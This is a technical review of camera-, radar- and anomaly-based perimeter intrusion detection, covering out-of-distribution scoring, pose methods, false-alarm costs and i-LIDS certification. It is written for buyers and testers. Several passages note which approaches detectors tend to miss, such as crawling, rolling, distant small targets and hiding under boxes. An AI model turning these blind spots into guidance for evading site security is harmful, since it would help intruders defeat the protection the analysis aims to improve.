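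On one day with a rainstorm, radar and video at a two-fence perimeter produced about 5,000 alarms, while the system combining them produced no false alarms, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2024). A lack of false alarms is useful only if the system still detects intruders. *Deliberate Motion Analytics Fused Radar and Video Test Results* (Russell) reports reliable detection both between the fences and beyond them, amid alarms from foliage and weather. However, Sandia was testing its own invention, and these results compare the combined system with its raw inputs. They do not show how much radar adds to a modern person detector when the intruder is hidden or disguised, and no published comparison appears to have measured that.

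How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the alarms. In an invented example, a camera misses 30% of hidden intruders, a radar misses 20%, and their misses are independent. If either sensor can trigger an alarm, the system misses only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of these intruders, but it produces the false alarms of both sensors. If an alarm requires both sensors, most false alarms disappear, but the miss rate rises to 44%. Sandia's software chooses between these rules depending on the circumstances.

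The 6% is too low when both sensors fail for the same reason. *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video* (2021), a set of slides on Sandia's tests, shows a crawling route towards a fence and a place where rocks blocked the radar. Rocks would also block a camera beside the radar. If the camera misses every intruder the radar misses, the combined system misses 20%, the same as the radar alone. A second camera on the far side of the rocks would cover the gap, though Lohani and colleagues point out that someone must then calibrate the cameras and match objects between their views. A pressure tube buried behind the rocks would cover the gap without needing a view.

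## Raising an alarm for anything unfamiliar

Camera software can detect intruders without recognising them as people if it raises an alarm for anything unfamiliar, just as a pressure tube responds to any weight. Developers can score how unfamiliar a detected object is, train a model on normal footage and flag departures from it, or list what may enter and treat everything else that moves as a possible intruder. Any of these methods could catch behaviour that nobody foresaw. But harmless things can be unfamiliar too, and at a busy site false alarms could outnumber real ones by tens of thousands to one.

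### Scoring how unfamiliar an object is

An out-of-distribution score measures how well an object fits what a network learned in training. The two best-known versions use the network's raw output for each class, before the software converts those outputs into probabilities. Write f_k for the raw output for class k. The maximum-probability score is

S_prob = the largest value, over all classes k, of exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

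The energy score, with its sign set so that a high value means familiar, is

S_energy = log Σ_j exp(f_j).

Suppose a detector is trained on the classes "person", "dog" and "car". Its raw outputs are 4, 1 and 0 for someone walking, and 1, −2 and −3 for someone crawling. Every output is three lower for the person crawling, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between outputs, so the maximum probability is 0.94 in both cases. The energy score drops from 4.07 to 1.07 because it also depends on the overall level of the outputs.

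Neither score adds anything to a detector whose only output is for "person", because the energy score is then just that output and the confidence score rises and falls with it.

Developers set a cut-off by running the network on familiar objects that they kept out of training and looking at the range of scores. *FindMeIfYouCan*, which tested detectors on objects from outside their training classes, placed the cut-off so that 95% of familiar objects scored above it. The software therefore flags about 5% of familiar objects as unfamiliar. This method needs no examples of unfamiliar objects, so a site owner wouldn't have to film people in disguise. For the same reason, the cut-off doesn't show how many such people the software would catch.

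Lee, Park and Kang (2026) show in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* that a single cut-off works badly when objects differ in size. They tested a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. Using one cut-off for all boxes wrongly flagged 20.1% of the familiar objects in one group of boxes and only 0.05% in another. These errors were most common in small boxes and boxes at the edge of the picture. At a fence, such a cut-off could flag ordinary foxes in the distance and accept strange objects near the camera.

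Lee and colleagues therefore rank each new box only against reference boxes of similar size, and treat boxes at the edge of the picture separately. If r of the n reference boxes score no higher than the new one, its rank is

(1 + r) / (n + 1).

If 30 of 999 reference boxes score no higher than the new box, the new box's rank is 0.031. The software flags any box with a rank below 0.05. This limits the share of familiar objects it flags to 5% if the new box and the reference boxes come from the same distribution. They may not if the reference boxes come from summer footage and the new box was recorded in snow. In the test, the share of familiar objects flagged varied from 0.8% to 7.5% between groups.

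Even a 5% chance of flagging each frame is high for video. If a fox is in view for 20 frames and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real figure would be lower because successive frames resemble each other, but an alarm rule should still require more than one flagged frame.

### How many unknown objects the scores catch

Lee and colleagues compared several scoring methods on two versions of the same detector, one trained on PASCAL VOC and the other on driving footage. The unknown objects came from COCO photographs that were meant to contain none of the training classes. The table gives the share of unknown objects that each method accepted as familiar when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

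| Method | Detector trained on everyday photographs | Detector trained on driving footage |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 72.0% | 80.8% |
| Energy | 57.4% | 60.0% |
| VOS | 46.4% | 45.9% |
| PLUM | 44.2% | 24.4% |

VOS retrains the detector with artificial outliers. As *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes such training, the developers treat the network's internal measurements of each known class as a Gaussian cloud and draw artificial examples from its sparse outer parts. They then train the detector to separate these examples from real objects. Lee and colleagues cite a later analysis in which VOS's advantage largely disappeared when the known and unknown objects came from the same photo collection. VOS may therefore have been responding partly to differences between the collections.

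PLUM, the method Lee and colleagues developed, needs no retraining. It takes the network's internal measurements z inside a box, compares them with the average μ_c for each known class c, and finds the smallest value of

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where Σ records how much the measurements normally vary together. A large distance suggests an unknown object. The software then ranks this distance among boxes of similar size.

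PLUM reads the last layer before the part of the network built specifically for the known classes. On PASCAL VOC, a known object scored higher than an unknown one 93% of the time with this layer, but only 65% of the time with a layer near the end. Training doesn't require the later layers to retain details that distinguish a giraffe from a horse if "giraffe" isn't one of the classes.

In one example, the detector called a giraffe a horse with a confidence of 0.96, but PLUM gave it a rank of only 0.002. A similar check might catch a crawling person whom the detector has labelled "dog". However, PLUM accepted a zebra that looked like a horse, and on PASCAL VOC it did worst on the smallest boxes. A distant intruder would also have a small box.

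These tests also define "unknown" as a new class of object, such as a zebra or a pizza. A crawling person belongs to a familiar class and is unusual only in posture, so PLUM may not flag crawling people at the 56% rate it achieved for unknown objects in photographs.

### Objects without a box get no score

All these methods score boxes that the detector has already drawn. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* defines the problem as deciding whether an object the detector has predicted belongs to a known class. If the detector draws no box around somebody in the grass, these methods have nothing to score and raise no alarm.

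The usual scores don't show this problem because they leave out objects that the detector draws no box around. *FindMeIfYouCan* found that a detector trained on driving footage made no predictions in 59% of the images in one set of unknown objects, so those images could not lower the score of any method tested.

When the same study counted the unknown objects that detectors overlooked, the results were much worse. The methods correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects that resembled a known class, the way a fox resembles a dog. For the least similar objects, methods that use only the detector's outputs identified about 3%, and methods that use its internal measurements identified about 9%.

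A larger model doesn't remove the problem if it only checks the detector's predictions. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses SAM3, a large pre-trained model that finds objects from a written description. The software gives SAM3 the class names the detector predicted, runs it on the same image, and uses the results to identify doubtful predictions. If the detector predicts nothing, the software has no class name to give SAM3.

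*FindMeIfYouCan* suggests lowering the detector's score threshold so that more boxes reach the out-of-distribution check. This could help with the many misses Miller and colleagues found in which the detector drew a box around the object but gave it only low class scores. However, detectors typically produce about 1,000 boxes per image before filtering, and at a fence most of them would contain grass, wire or shadow. None of these is a familiar object either, so a score that measures only familiarity could flag them all.

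Scoring the whole image doesn't require a box, but a person who appears small changes only a small part of the image. In the test by Zimmermann and colleagues described earlier, rejecting unfamiliar images hardly raised the share of people the detector found in the remaining images.

### Learning what normal footage looks like

Anomaly detection can work directly on video, without a person detector. Developers train a model on footage of the site without intrusions, and the model flags footage unlike the training footage.

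One common model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a piece of video into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. Training on normal footage makes it good at rebuilding swaying grass and an empty fence. It should do worse on a person it has never encountered. The reconstruction error is

e = average over all pixels of (original brightness − rebuilt brightness)².

Lohani and colleagues tested an autoencoder of their own on the i-LIDS footage of two sterile zones. It has only about 61,000 adjustable numbers. The software compares each new error with a running average and standard deviation:

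z = (e − average error) / standard deviation of the error.

If the average error is 0.020 and the standard deviation is 0.004, an error of 0.034 gives z = 3.5. The system raises an alarm if z is above its threshold.

Lohani and colleagues compared the autoencoder with Nayak's system, which uses a YOLO person detector. In the first second or two, Nayak's system often failed to find people who crawled, rolled or dragged themselves along. It found some of them later, when they stood up. This is direct evidence from intrusion footage that a person detector can miss people who move in these ways. Lohani and colleagues attributed the misses to training photographs that show "only standing humans", but they inferred this from the missed events and did not run a controlled comparison of postures. The quoted phrase is also an overstatement, because the PASCAL VOC photographs include people riding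 horses and bicycles, although crawling people are rare in them.

The autoencoder detected more intrusions within the first two seconds. It still had trouble with flickering light and with people who were not upright or who matched the background, and it was still missing distant intruders after ten seconds. A distant person changes few pixels, so the average error barely rises.

Birds, sudden changes in light and flickering at night caused the autoencoder's false alarms. It raised fewer than Nayak's system on one camera view, but Nayak's system raised none on the other. The autoencoder also had the advantage of being trained on the same view it was tested on, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform at a new site without retraining.

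Another weakness is that neural networks can rebuild things they were never trained on. *STEP* (Micorek, Koziński and Possegger, 2026) points out that there is no guarantee that every anomaly will increase the reconstruction error. An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild foxes and shadows could also rebuild a low, dark human figure quite well.

### Scoring posture by its likelihood

A model can instead estimate directly how likely a movement is. Hirschorn and Avidan (2022), in *Normalizing Flows for Human Pose Anomaly Detection*, did this with skeletons, the positions of a person's joints over time. Their method works as follows:

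1. A separate network finds each person in each frame and marks their joints. A tracker links each person's joints from frame to frame.
2. The software cuts each track into windows of 16 or 24 frames and rescales them. This removes most of the information about where the person was and how large they appeared.
3. A normalising flow, a chain of reversible calculations, turns each window x into a new set of numbers z = f(x). In each of its eight steps, it rescales and mixes the numbers. It then uses half of them to calculate how far to stretch and shift the other half.
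4. Training on normal footage adjusts these steps so that normal windows end up close to the centre μ of a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution.
5. The software calculates the likelihood of each new window and gives the frame the lowest value among the people in it. A value below the threshold counts as an anomaly.

The likelihood comes from

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + Σ_i log |det J_i|,

where log p_Z(z) = constant − ½‖z − μ‖². J_i is the matrix of derivatives of step i, and its determinant measures how much that step stretches or squeezes the space. Without this correction, the flow could make every window look likely by squeezing them all towards the centre.

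For example, suppose the flow models only speed, and normal walking speeds average 1.4 metres a second with a standard deviation of 0.2. The flow then needs only one step, z = (speed − 1.4) / 0.2, and the correction is the same for everyone. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second has z = 1, which contributes −0.5 to the log-likelihood. Someone crawling at 0.6 has z = −4, which contributes −8. The crawling speed is therefore about 1,800 (e^7.5) times less likely.

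Hirschorn and Avidan tested the method on ShanghaiTech, a set of videos from 13 cameras on a university campus, with anomalies that include running, fighting and cycling. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the software scores a random anomalous frame as more unusual than a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%. The method reached 85.9%, the best published result at the time. On UBnormal, a set of computer-generated scenes, it reached 71.8% after training on normal footage alone.

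The model did not do as well at every site. Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Pose-based Anomaly Detection*, retrained it on CHAD, a car park dataset, where it scored only 60.6%. An older method that had done much worse on ShanghaiTech scored 64.9% there.

They also reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of anomalous frames the model misses equals the share of normal frames it wrongly flags. It was 22% on ShanghaiTech and 43% on CHAD. At 22%, the model would wrongly flag about 13 minutes of every hour of normal footage. A model with an impressive AUROC can therefore be unusable for guards without a much stricter threshold.

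### Newer pose methods, and why they inherit the detector's misses

Scores on the standard tests have risen since 2022. *Bounding-Box Trajectories Matter for Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reached 88.6% on ShanghaiTech by combining poses with the paths of the boxes around people and objects. It reached 73.8% on UBnormal, where the object detector's class labels flipped between frames and its confidence scores were low and noisy.

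Micorek and colleagues made a larger improvement on UBnormal, scoring 90.1%, 12.2 points above the previous best skeleton-based method. Their model learns which movements are likely by training on normal ones with added noise. Noise added directly to joint positions produces impossible bodies, so they first describe each movement as a combination of common patterns, such as walking across the view or towards the camera. They then add noise to the strength of each pattern, which produces something closer to a real movement.

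High scores on a familiar dataset don't guarantee success elsewhere. *Action Hints* (2025) lists results for MoCoDAD, an earlier skeleton method, trained only on UBnormal. It scored 76.0% on ShanghaiTech but 52.0%, little better than guessing, on UCF-Crime, a collection of crime footage from many places. *Action Hints* tries to avoid retraining at each site by learning from a general collection of human actions.

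Some tests also leave out events that skeleton data can't capture. According to *Reliability-Aware Prototype Calibration for Frozen Pose-Flow Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), the "human-related" versions of ShanghaiTech and UBnormal exclude events dominated by vehicles or fire. That is reasonable for comparing skeleton methods, but a buyer who wants to know what share of all intrusions a system would detect needs a test that includes every kind of event.

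A pose method can score only people whom an earlier network has detected. If that network misses someone who is crawling, the method has no skeleton to score. Hirschorn and Avidan could not test their method on two popular datasets because the people were too small and blurred for the software to extract skeletons. Their method also mistook people dragging objects for ordinary walkers, because a skeleton doesn't show what someone is carrying. If two Marines carried a box that hid them completely, the software could not extract a useful skeleton of either one.

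A poorly detected skeleton can also cause a miss. Micorek and colleagues multiply the anomaly score by the pose network's average confidence, which prevents many false detections caused by tracking errors. Suppose a crawling person has an anomaly score of 6, but the network's average confidence in the joints is only 0.3. The final score is 1.8, the same as for a slightly unusual walker with a score of 2 and a confidence of 0.9. If the network has more trouble finding joints in unusual postures, this adjustment suppresses some of the anomalies that matter most.

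A pose method may add little in a sterile zone, even when it works. Nobody should be there, so detecting a person's skeleton is enough to raise an alarm. A model trained on people walking would also classify an intruder who walks across as normal. Pose methods make more sense where people are allowed but some behaviour isn't, such as a yard where staff walk about during the day.

### Asking a language model what looks unusual

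Models trained on text and pictures could in principle detect unusual events without training on footage from the site. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* uses CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a sentence, with four fixed sentences as prompts. The system reached 84.1% on indoor scenes where people fell, lay down, fought or sat, which matched the prompts well. It reached only 70.3% on the ShanghaiTech dataset, because the prompts did not describe cycling, skateboarding or vehicles. Whoever writes a fixed list of prompts must still foresee what an intruder will do.

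In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) gave clips of one to three seconds to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025. They asked it the broader question of whether the clips contained any human behaviour that was out of the ordinary, unexpected or unsafe. They then repeated the test with the dataset's list of anomalies added to the prompt.

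For three-second clips from ShanghaiTech, the prompt that eventually did best produced these results:

| Prompt | Anomalous clips detected | Flagged clips that were anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| General definition of an anomaly | 4.5% | 100% |
| Same definition with a list of anomalies | 53.3% | 81.2% |

With the general prompt, the model made almost no false detections, but it called nearly everything normal. Telling it what to look for helped a lot, though a site owner can't list behaviour that nobody has foreseen. Newer or larger models may do better.

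The 81% precision would also be lower if anomalies were less common in the test videos. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues count about 17,000 anomalous frames among 42,000, or roughly 40%. If the same share of clips were anomalous, the model must have wrongly flagged about 8% of the normal ones. At that rate, an hour of similar normal activity, or 1,200 three-second clips, would produce about 100 false detections. An empty strip of grass would presumably produce fewer.

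### Listing what may enter

Lohani and colleagues suggest a list of permitted objects, which is a simpler way to deal with unforeseen intruders and would work well against the Marines' disguises. A moving fir tree or cardboard box isn't a permitted object, such as a small animal, so it would raise an alarm even if the detector found no person. The software would only have to detect the movement and avoid mistaking the object for a permitted one.

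With that last condition, the system can still miss a person it mistakes for something harmless. Suppose the classifier gives a crawling person a score of 0.60 for "dog" and 0.30 for "person". A system that requires at least 0.50 for "person" raises no alarm. Neither does a system that follows the new rule and ignores anything scoring at least 0.50 for "dog".

The owner can require an animal score of at least 0.90 before the system ignores a detection. The crawling person then triggers an alarm, but so does every real dog or fox that scores below 0.90, perhaps because it is far away or facing the camera. No one has published a measurement of how often current classifiers label crawling people as animals, so a site owner would have to film both people and animals to find the right setting.

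Windblown litter is harder still. It can set off a series of alarms on a windy night if it isn't on the list, but if the owner adds it, the software may ignore a cardboard box with somebody underneath. Analysing how the object moves, as Sandia's software does, could help to distinguish litter from a person under a box.

Rain, shadows and swaying branches create many moving patches with no recognisable object in them. A strict version of the rule would raise an alarm for each patch. This amounts to motion detection with an exemption for recognised animals, so it brings back many of the false alarms that manufacturers added classifiers to prevent.

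Anomaly detection can produce the list automatically. Lohani and colleagues note that their autoencoder implicitly authorises whatever appears in its training footage. Nobody has to name the foxes, but the resulting list is hard to inspect. If a worker knelt to repair the fence during the training period, the model may have learned that a kneeling person there is normal. A deer that first appears the following winter may raise an alarm every night.

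### What the false alarms cost

A hypothetical site shows why small percentages matter. Its cameras record 5,000 harmless motion events a day, including animals, leaves, shadows and rain. That number is high but possible, because radar and video produced about as many alarms in one day during a rainstorm in Sandia's test. In this example, one person a year tries to get in, and an operator spends 30 seconds on each alarm.

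| Share of harmless events that raise an alarm | False alarms a day | False alarms a year | Operator time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 91,250 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 1% | 50 | 18,250 | 25 minutes |
| 0.02% | 1 | 365 | 30 seconds |

An out-of-distribution score with the usual 95% cut-off flags 5% of familiar objects. At that rate, the site gets about 91,000 false alarms for each attempted intrusion. This cut-off is useful for comparing methods, but it is far too loose for an alarm at this site.

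A stricter cut-off needs more data. Under the ranking method of Lee and colleagues, the lowest possible rank with n reference boxes is 1/(n + 1), so the developers need at least 4,999 boxes in each size group to flag only 0.02% of harmless events. The site could record that many in a few days, but rare weather and seasonal animals would still be missing. It is also unclear how many intruders would score below that cut-off.

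Suppose the system detects 95% of intruders when it raises an alarm for 5% of harmless events, and 70% when it raises an alarm for 1%. The more sensitive setting produces 73,000 more false alarms a year. With one intrusion attempt a year, it catches one more intruder every four years on average, and produces 292,000 more false alarms in that time. That might be worthwhile at a nuclear plant, but probably not at a garden furniture warehouse.

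Forty such sites on the 5% setting would send a monitoring centre 10,000 false alarms a day. Checking them would take more than 83 hours, so the centre would need over ten people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks and no other duties. On the 1% setting, the checks would take just under 17 hours.

These calculations assume that the operator judges the last clip as carefully as the first. Lohani and colleagues did not measure how reliably people check clips after hundreds of false alarms. An operator who has dismissed 249 clips of foxes and rain may well dismiss a clip of someone crawling in the distance too. The system would then count as having detected the intruder, although nobody responded.

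There is better evidence about what customers do when the workload becomes too high. The shops in Uruguay described earlier switched their systems off, which reduced the detection rate to zero. A setting with a lower detection rate may therefore protect a site better if the staff keep using the system.

A second automatic check can reduce the workload, but it can also discard real intruders. If the model tested by Yao and colleagues performed as well on alarm clips from this site as it did on ShanghaiTech with a list of anomalies in the prompt, it would cut false alarms from 250 a day to about 20. It would also keep only 53% of the real alarms, so the overall detection rate would fall from 95% to about 51%. The 1% setting without a second check would detect more intruders, 70%, with 50 false alarms a day. Asking the model whether a clip shows a person would be a different and probably easier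 task, but the owner would have to test it with people crawling.

Limiting the area is more dependable because it reduces the number of harmless events without making the system less sensitive. If only 100 of the 5,000 daily events occur in the sterile zone, the owner can use the 5% setting there and get five false alarms a day, which take two and a half minutes to check. The rest of the site can keep an ordinary person detector with a stricter threshold. The zone must have no gaps, because an intruder who enters without crossing it would face only the ordinary detector.

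## Testing on recorded footage

An owner who chooses a sensitive setting for a sterile zone still has to find out which intruders the system detects. The cheapest way is to play recordings of known intrusions to the system and count the alarms. This tests every product on the same intruders in the same weather, and a supplier can repeat the test after each software update. The best-known recordings are in the British government's Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS), which Lohani and colleagues used to compare a person detector with an autoencoder.

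### What the i-LIDS footage contains

i-LIDS dates from 2006 and covers several surveillance tasks, such as spotting abandoned bags and illegally parked cars. In the sterile-zone scenario, two fixed cameras each film a strip beside a security fence, and the system should raise an alarm whenever a person is in the strip. The Home Office's *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) lists nine ways in which the actors approach the fence: walking, walking with a ladder, running, walking in a crouch, running in a crouch, creeping, crawling, dragging the body along the ground, and rolling like a log. They come alone or in pairs, at three distances from the camera, by day and night, and in rain, snow and fog.

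Besides the foxes, litter and fence shadows mentioned earlier, the footage includes insects on the lens, flickering lights and cameras switching between colour and monochrome. That switch changes almost every pixel at once, so it is a hard test for any system that relies on motion detection.

The intruders are fairly large in the picture. Even at the farthest positions, a standard test target would fill about 10% of the image height, more than the 8% that Axis recommends for a person. But the pictures are only 576 lines high, so the target would span about 58 lines, and a person lying flat would span far fewer.

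The Home Office divided the footage into three sets of about 24 hours each. Manufacturers and academic researchers could buy a training set to develop their software and a test set to check it. The Home Office kept the third set private for official evaluations. Lohani and colleagues count 216 intrusions in the test set, 113 from one camera and 103 from the other.

### How the official evaluation worked

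Under the 2011 procedure, a manufacturer first ran its system on the whole test set and reported the score, without having used any of that footage to configure the system. A score of at least 0.7 qualified it for an evaluation on the private footage, which went as follows:

1. The manufacturer delivered the system with one channel set up for each of the two camera views.
2. The evaluators played the private tapes in random order. They ignored everything in the first five minutes of each sequence, so that the software could adapt to the scene.
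3. They recorded when each alarm began. An alarm within ten seconds of the start of an intrusion counted as a detection, and they ignored any further alarms in those ten seconds.
4. Any later alarm counted as a false alarm, even if the intruder was still in view. When several false alarms came in quick succession, the evaluators counted at most one every five seconds.
5. They calculated a score. If it was high enough, the system went into a catalogue for government buyers and operators of critical infrastructure.

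The Home Office kept the pass mark secret and told applicants only that it was considerably stricter than 0.7. A buyer could therefore learn that a system had passed, but not how many intruders it could miss and still pass.

The system reported alarms through an electrical relay, which showed when an alarm occurred but not where in the picture. If a rabbit set off the alarm just after somebody began rolling across the strip, the evaluators would have counted the roll as detected. Such coincidences were probably rare, but they are more likely in footage with many distractions.

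### How the score works

The score combines the detection rate r and the precision p:

F1 = (a + 1)rp / (r + ap),

where a is the weight on detection. In the guide's example, r is 0.40, p is 0.80 and a is 0.55, so

F1 = (1.55 × 0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 + 0.55 × 0.80) = 0.496 / 0.84 = 0.59.

With a very large a, the score is almost equal to the detection rate. With a close to zero, it is almost equal to the precision. The effect of values in between is easier to see when the same formula is written with counts. For D detected intrusions, M misses and N false alarms,

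F1 = (a + 1)D / [(a + 1)D + aM + N].

For a system with a nearly perfect score, one more miss costs about a times as much as one more false alarm.

The Home Office set a different weight for each of two uses. In "event recording", where the system only decides what to save for later viewing, a is 75, so misses dominate the score. In "operational alert", where a guard responds to each alarm, a is only 0.65. At the top of the scale, missing an intruder then costs less than raising a false alarm. (Lohani and colleagues restate the weights as square roots and give 0.87 for event recording. The square root of 75 is about 8.7, so this looks like a misplaced decimal point, and it makes the two uses seem much more alike than they are.)

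The operational-alert score favours precision, and developers design their systems accordingly. Lohani and colleagues cite one such system, whose designers chose a high alarm threshold to eliminate false alarms. This makes the system more likely to miss people in odd postures.

### What one score can hide

Suppose a test contains 200 intrusions, and in 10 of them the intruder rolls. System A misses all 10 rolling intruders, catches the other 190 and raises 10 false alarms. Its detection rate r is 190/200, or 0.95, and its precision p is the same because 190 of its 200 alarms are real. When r and p are equal, the score equals them both whatever the weight, so system A scores 0.95.

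The table compares it with two other invented systems. System B misses ten walkers at the far end of the strip. System C catches everyone but raises ten more false alarms than the others.

| System | Rolls detected | False alarms | Score for operational alert | Score for event recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| C | 10 of 10 | 20 | 0.943 | 0.999 |

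Systems A and B get the same score, although anyone who rolls can cross A's strip without triggering an alarm. A even scores higher than C in the operational-alert column. If a developer fixed A so that it detected all ten rolls, its score would still fall if the fix added more than seven false alarms.

Testers should report the detection rate separately for each behaviour, each distance and each condition, such as night or fog. This would take little extra work for the i-LIDS footage library, because its index already records how each intruder moved, how far away they were, the weather and the time of day, although the official score doesn't use those labels.

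Some combinations of approach, distance and time of day also matter, since a system may detect people rolling nearby but miss them far away. But nine approaches, three distances and four times of day make 108 combinations, and the public test set has an average of two intrusions for each. That is too few to estimate a detection rate for each combination. Live trials have the same problem.

The precision in the score is also misleading because the test footage contains about ten intrusions an hour, while a real site may have one a year. If system A's test lasted 24 hours, its 10 false alarms would amount to 3,650 a year from a single camera. With one intrusion a year, its precision would be about 0.03% instead of 95%. The real false alarm rate might be lower, because a test library may contain more distractions than an ordinary day, but the buyer should still ask for false alarms per camera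 per day as well as the precision.

### Late alarms and repeated alarms

Lohani and colleagues object most strongly to the rule that an alarm is false if it comes more than ten seconds after the intrusion begins. In their example, an intrusion begins at the 9th second of a video and the system raises alarms at the 22nd and 37th seconds. The i-LIDS rules count this as one miss and two false alarms. But the guard would receive two clips showing the intruder, and would be unlikely to consider either alarm false.

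The Home Office had some reason to penalise repeated and late alarms. A guard who receives six alarms about one person has more clips to check, and an alarm after 13 seconds may come too late if the intruder needs only 12 to reach the fence. But sending repeated alarms about a real intruder is a different fault from reporting foxes, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

Scoring each frame separately, as some researchers do, is no solution. Missing one intruder completely can then cost the same as missing a few frames of each of many intruders, all of whom set off an alarm. Lohani and colleagues propose "edge-level" scoring instead, which concentrates on the start of an intrusion:

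- An alarm within a chosen time of the start counts as a detection. If there is none, the intrusion counts as a miss.
- The scorer ignores later alarms while the intruder is still in the protected area.
- An alarm outside the intrusion counts as false, with a few frames of tolerance at either end because nobody can mark the exact frame in which a person enters.

They scored the same two systems under all three sets of rules, after reducing the video to five frames a second and correcting some of the labels. On the first camera view, the choice of rules changed which system looked better:

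| Scoring rule | Nayak's person detector | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame | Higher detection rate and precision | Lower on both |
| i-LIDS, 10 seconds | High detection rate, poor precision | Good on both |
| Edge-level, 1 or 2 seconds | Lower detection rate | Higher detection rate |
| Edge-level, 10 seconds | Similar overall | Similar overall |

Under the i-LIDS rules, most of the repeated alarms from Nayak's system counted as false alarms. The two scoring methods differed most on the second view, where the system's precision was 100% under edge-level scoring but poor under the i-LIDS rules. A buyer who saw only the i-LIDS figure might have rejected the system, wrongly believing that it responded to animals and shadows.

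A shorter time limit also exposes failures on unusual postures. With a ten-second limit, a roll can count as detected even if the system, like Nayak's, responds only after the intruder has stood up. The one- and two-second limits exclude most of these cases. Results broken down by behaviour should therefore also include the time to the first alarm, or the intruder's posture when it was raised.

Edge-level scoring has its own weaknesses. Lohani and colleagues merge intrusions that overlap in time, so if one person walks across the strip while another crawls, an alarm for the walker counts as detecting both. The stricter i-LIDS rules require a separate alarm for each intrusion. Edge-level scoring also ignores repeated alarms, so a system that reports the same intruder twenty times gets the same score as one that reports them once. Lohani and colleagues suggest counting the extra alarms separately.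 A one-second limit may be stricter than a site needs if the fence takes a minute to climb.

### What recorded footage cannot show

A library of footage can test only the behaviour that somebody has filmed. The nine approaches in the sterile-zone footage don't include somersaulting, hiding under a box or hiding behind a tree. A system with a perfect score could therefore still miss most of the methods the Marines used. The intruders are also all people, as Lohani and colleagues point out, so the footage doesn't test what happens when a car drives in.

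The Home Office later added thermal and near-infrared footage with bicycles, boats and swimmers, but the list of approaches still doesn't include disguises. Synthetic images can fill some gaps more cheaply than filming, but only for behaviour that somebody has thought of.

A good score may also not carry over to another site. The sterile-zone footage shows only two views with similar settings, and Lohani and colleagues warn that software can easily learn such scenes, especially when developers train it on labelled examples. The official procedure also allowed the manufacturer to optimise a separate channel for each view. This is partly fair, because a good installer would tune the system at a real site too, but it measures performance after the manufacturer has tuned the system rather than after an ordinary installer has spent an afternoon doing so. A more demanding test would tune the system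 on one view and score it on the other.

Developers can tune a system to the library without meaning to cheat. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good settings, each with a true score of 0.90, and their measured scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 20 measured scores will be about 0.94 on average, so a developer who reports it overstates the system's performance.

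Keeping some footage private makes it harder for developers to tune a system to the test, because they cannot try settings on that footage. This protection weakens if manufacturers return with revised systems and are tested on the same private footage. The Home Office gave each manufacturer feedback on its system's performance and deficiencies, so after several rounds a manufacturer could learn to fix the failures in that footage without improving elsewhere.

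Recorded footage also bypasses the site's own camera, lens and lighting. In *Investigation of the performance of video analytics systems with compressed video*, Mahendrarajah (2011) pointed out that manufacturers had earned their i-LIDS approvals on uncompressed video, and examined how compression affects the detection rate of an approved system. Compression discards fine detail to save bandwidth, and a distant person lying in grass already shows little detail. An owner whose cameras send compressed video should therefore ask for a test at the same compression setting.

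These limits matter less for finding faults than for certifying a product. If a system misses every roll in the i-LIDS footage, the supplier has found a serious problem without staging a live test. Detecting every roll would show only that the system works on those actors in front of those two cameras.

### Standards and certification today

Manufacturers can no longer get the library from its original distributor. The Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* announced that distribution of the datasets would end on 30 November 2014, but that BRE, a British testing and research organisation, would continue to sell evaluations. These covered the sterile-zone scenario, so they presumably still included crawling, body dragging and rolling. There appears to be no later public confirmation that BRE still offers them. A supplier that advertises i-LIDS approval should be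 able to give the approval date and the software version tested, because a system approved in 2012 may now use an entirely different detector.

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the British government's adviser on physical security, has evaluation schemes for perimeter systems, but none specifically for video analytics. According to NPSA's *Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems Evaluation Schemes*, last updated in December 2023, only the scheme for sensors mounted on fences and other barriers is open. The schemes for free-standing and wide-area systems, either of which might suit a camera, are closed and under review.

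NPSA tests products with simulated attacks and grades them by the ability of the attackers they resist. It does not publish the grades, and it supplies the standards only on request. It doesn't say in its public description whether the attackers crawl, roll or disguise themselves, so a site owner would have to ask.

A product that passes keeps its approval for two years. At each renewal, a laboratory reviews the manufacturer's list of changes and recommends whether to test the product again. Unless a review leads to an earlier test, NPSA requires new detection trials only in the twelfth year. This may be reasonable for a wire on a fence, but it would be risky for a trained detector, which may behave differently after each retraining.

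NPSA's catalogue still includes video products. NPSA's *Detection Systems* lists Honeywell's Active Alert, for example, and a separate entry covers version 5.0 of a Digital Barriers system for sterile zones. A listing shows that the product passed an evaluation, possibly years ago.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first international standard for the performance of video analytics, IEC 62676-6, in February 2026. It is Part 6 of *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications*. While the standard was still a draft, Security World Market's *Euralarm members help define video analytics standards* reported that no existing standard covered the subject and that buyers had no way to compare products. European standards bodies approved the text in March 2026 and have until 30 April 2027 to adopt it nationally. Adoption alone does not oblige manufacturers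 to have their products graded.

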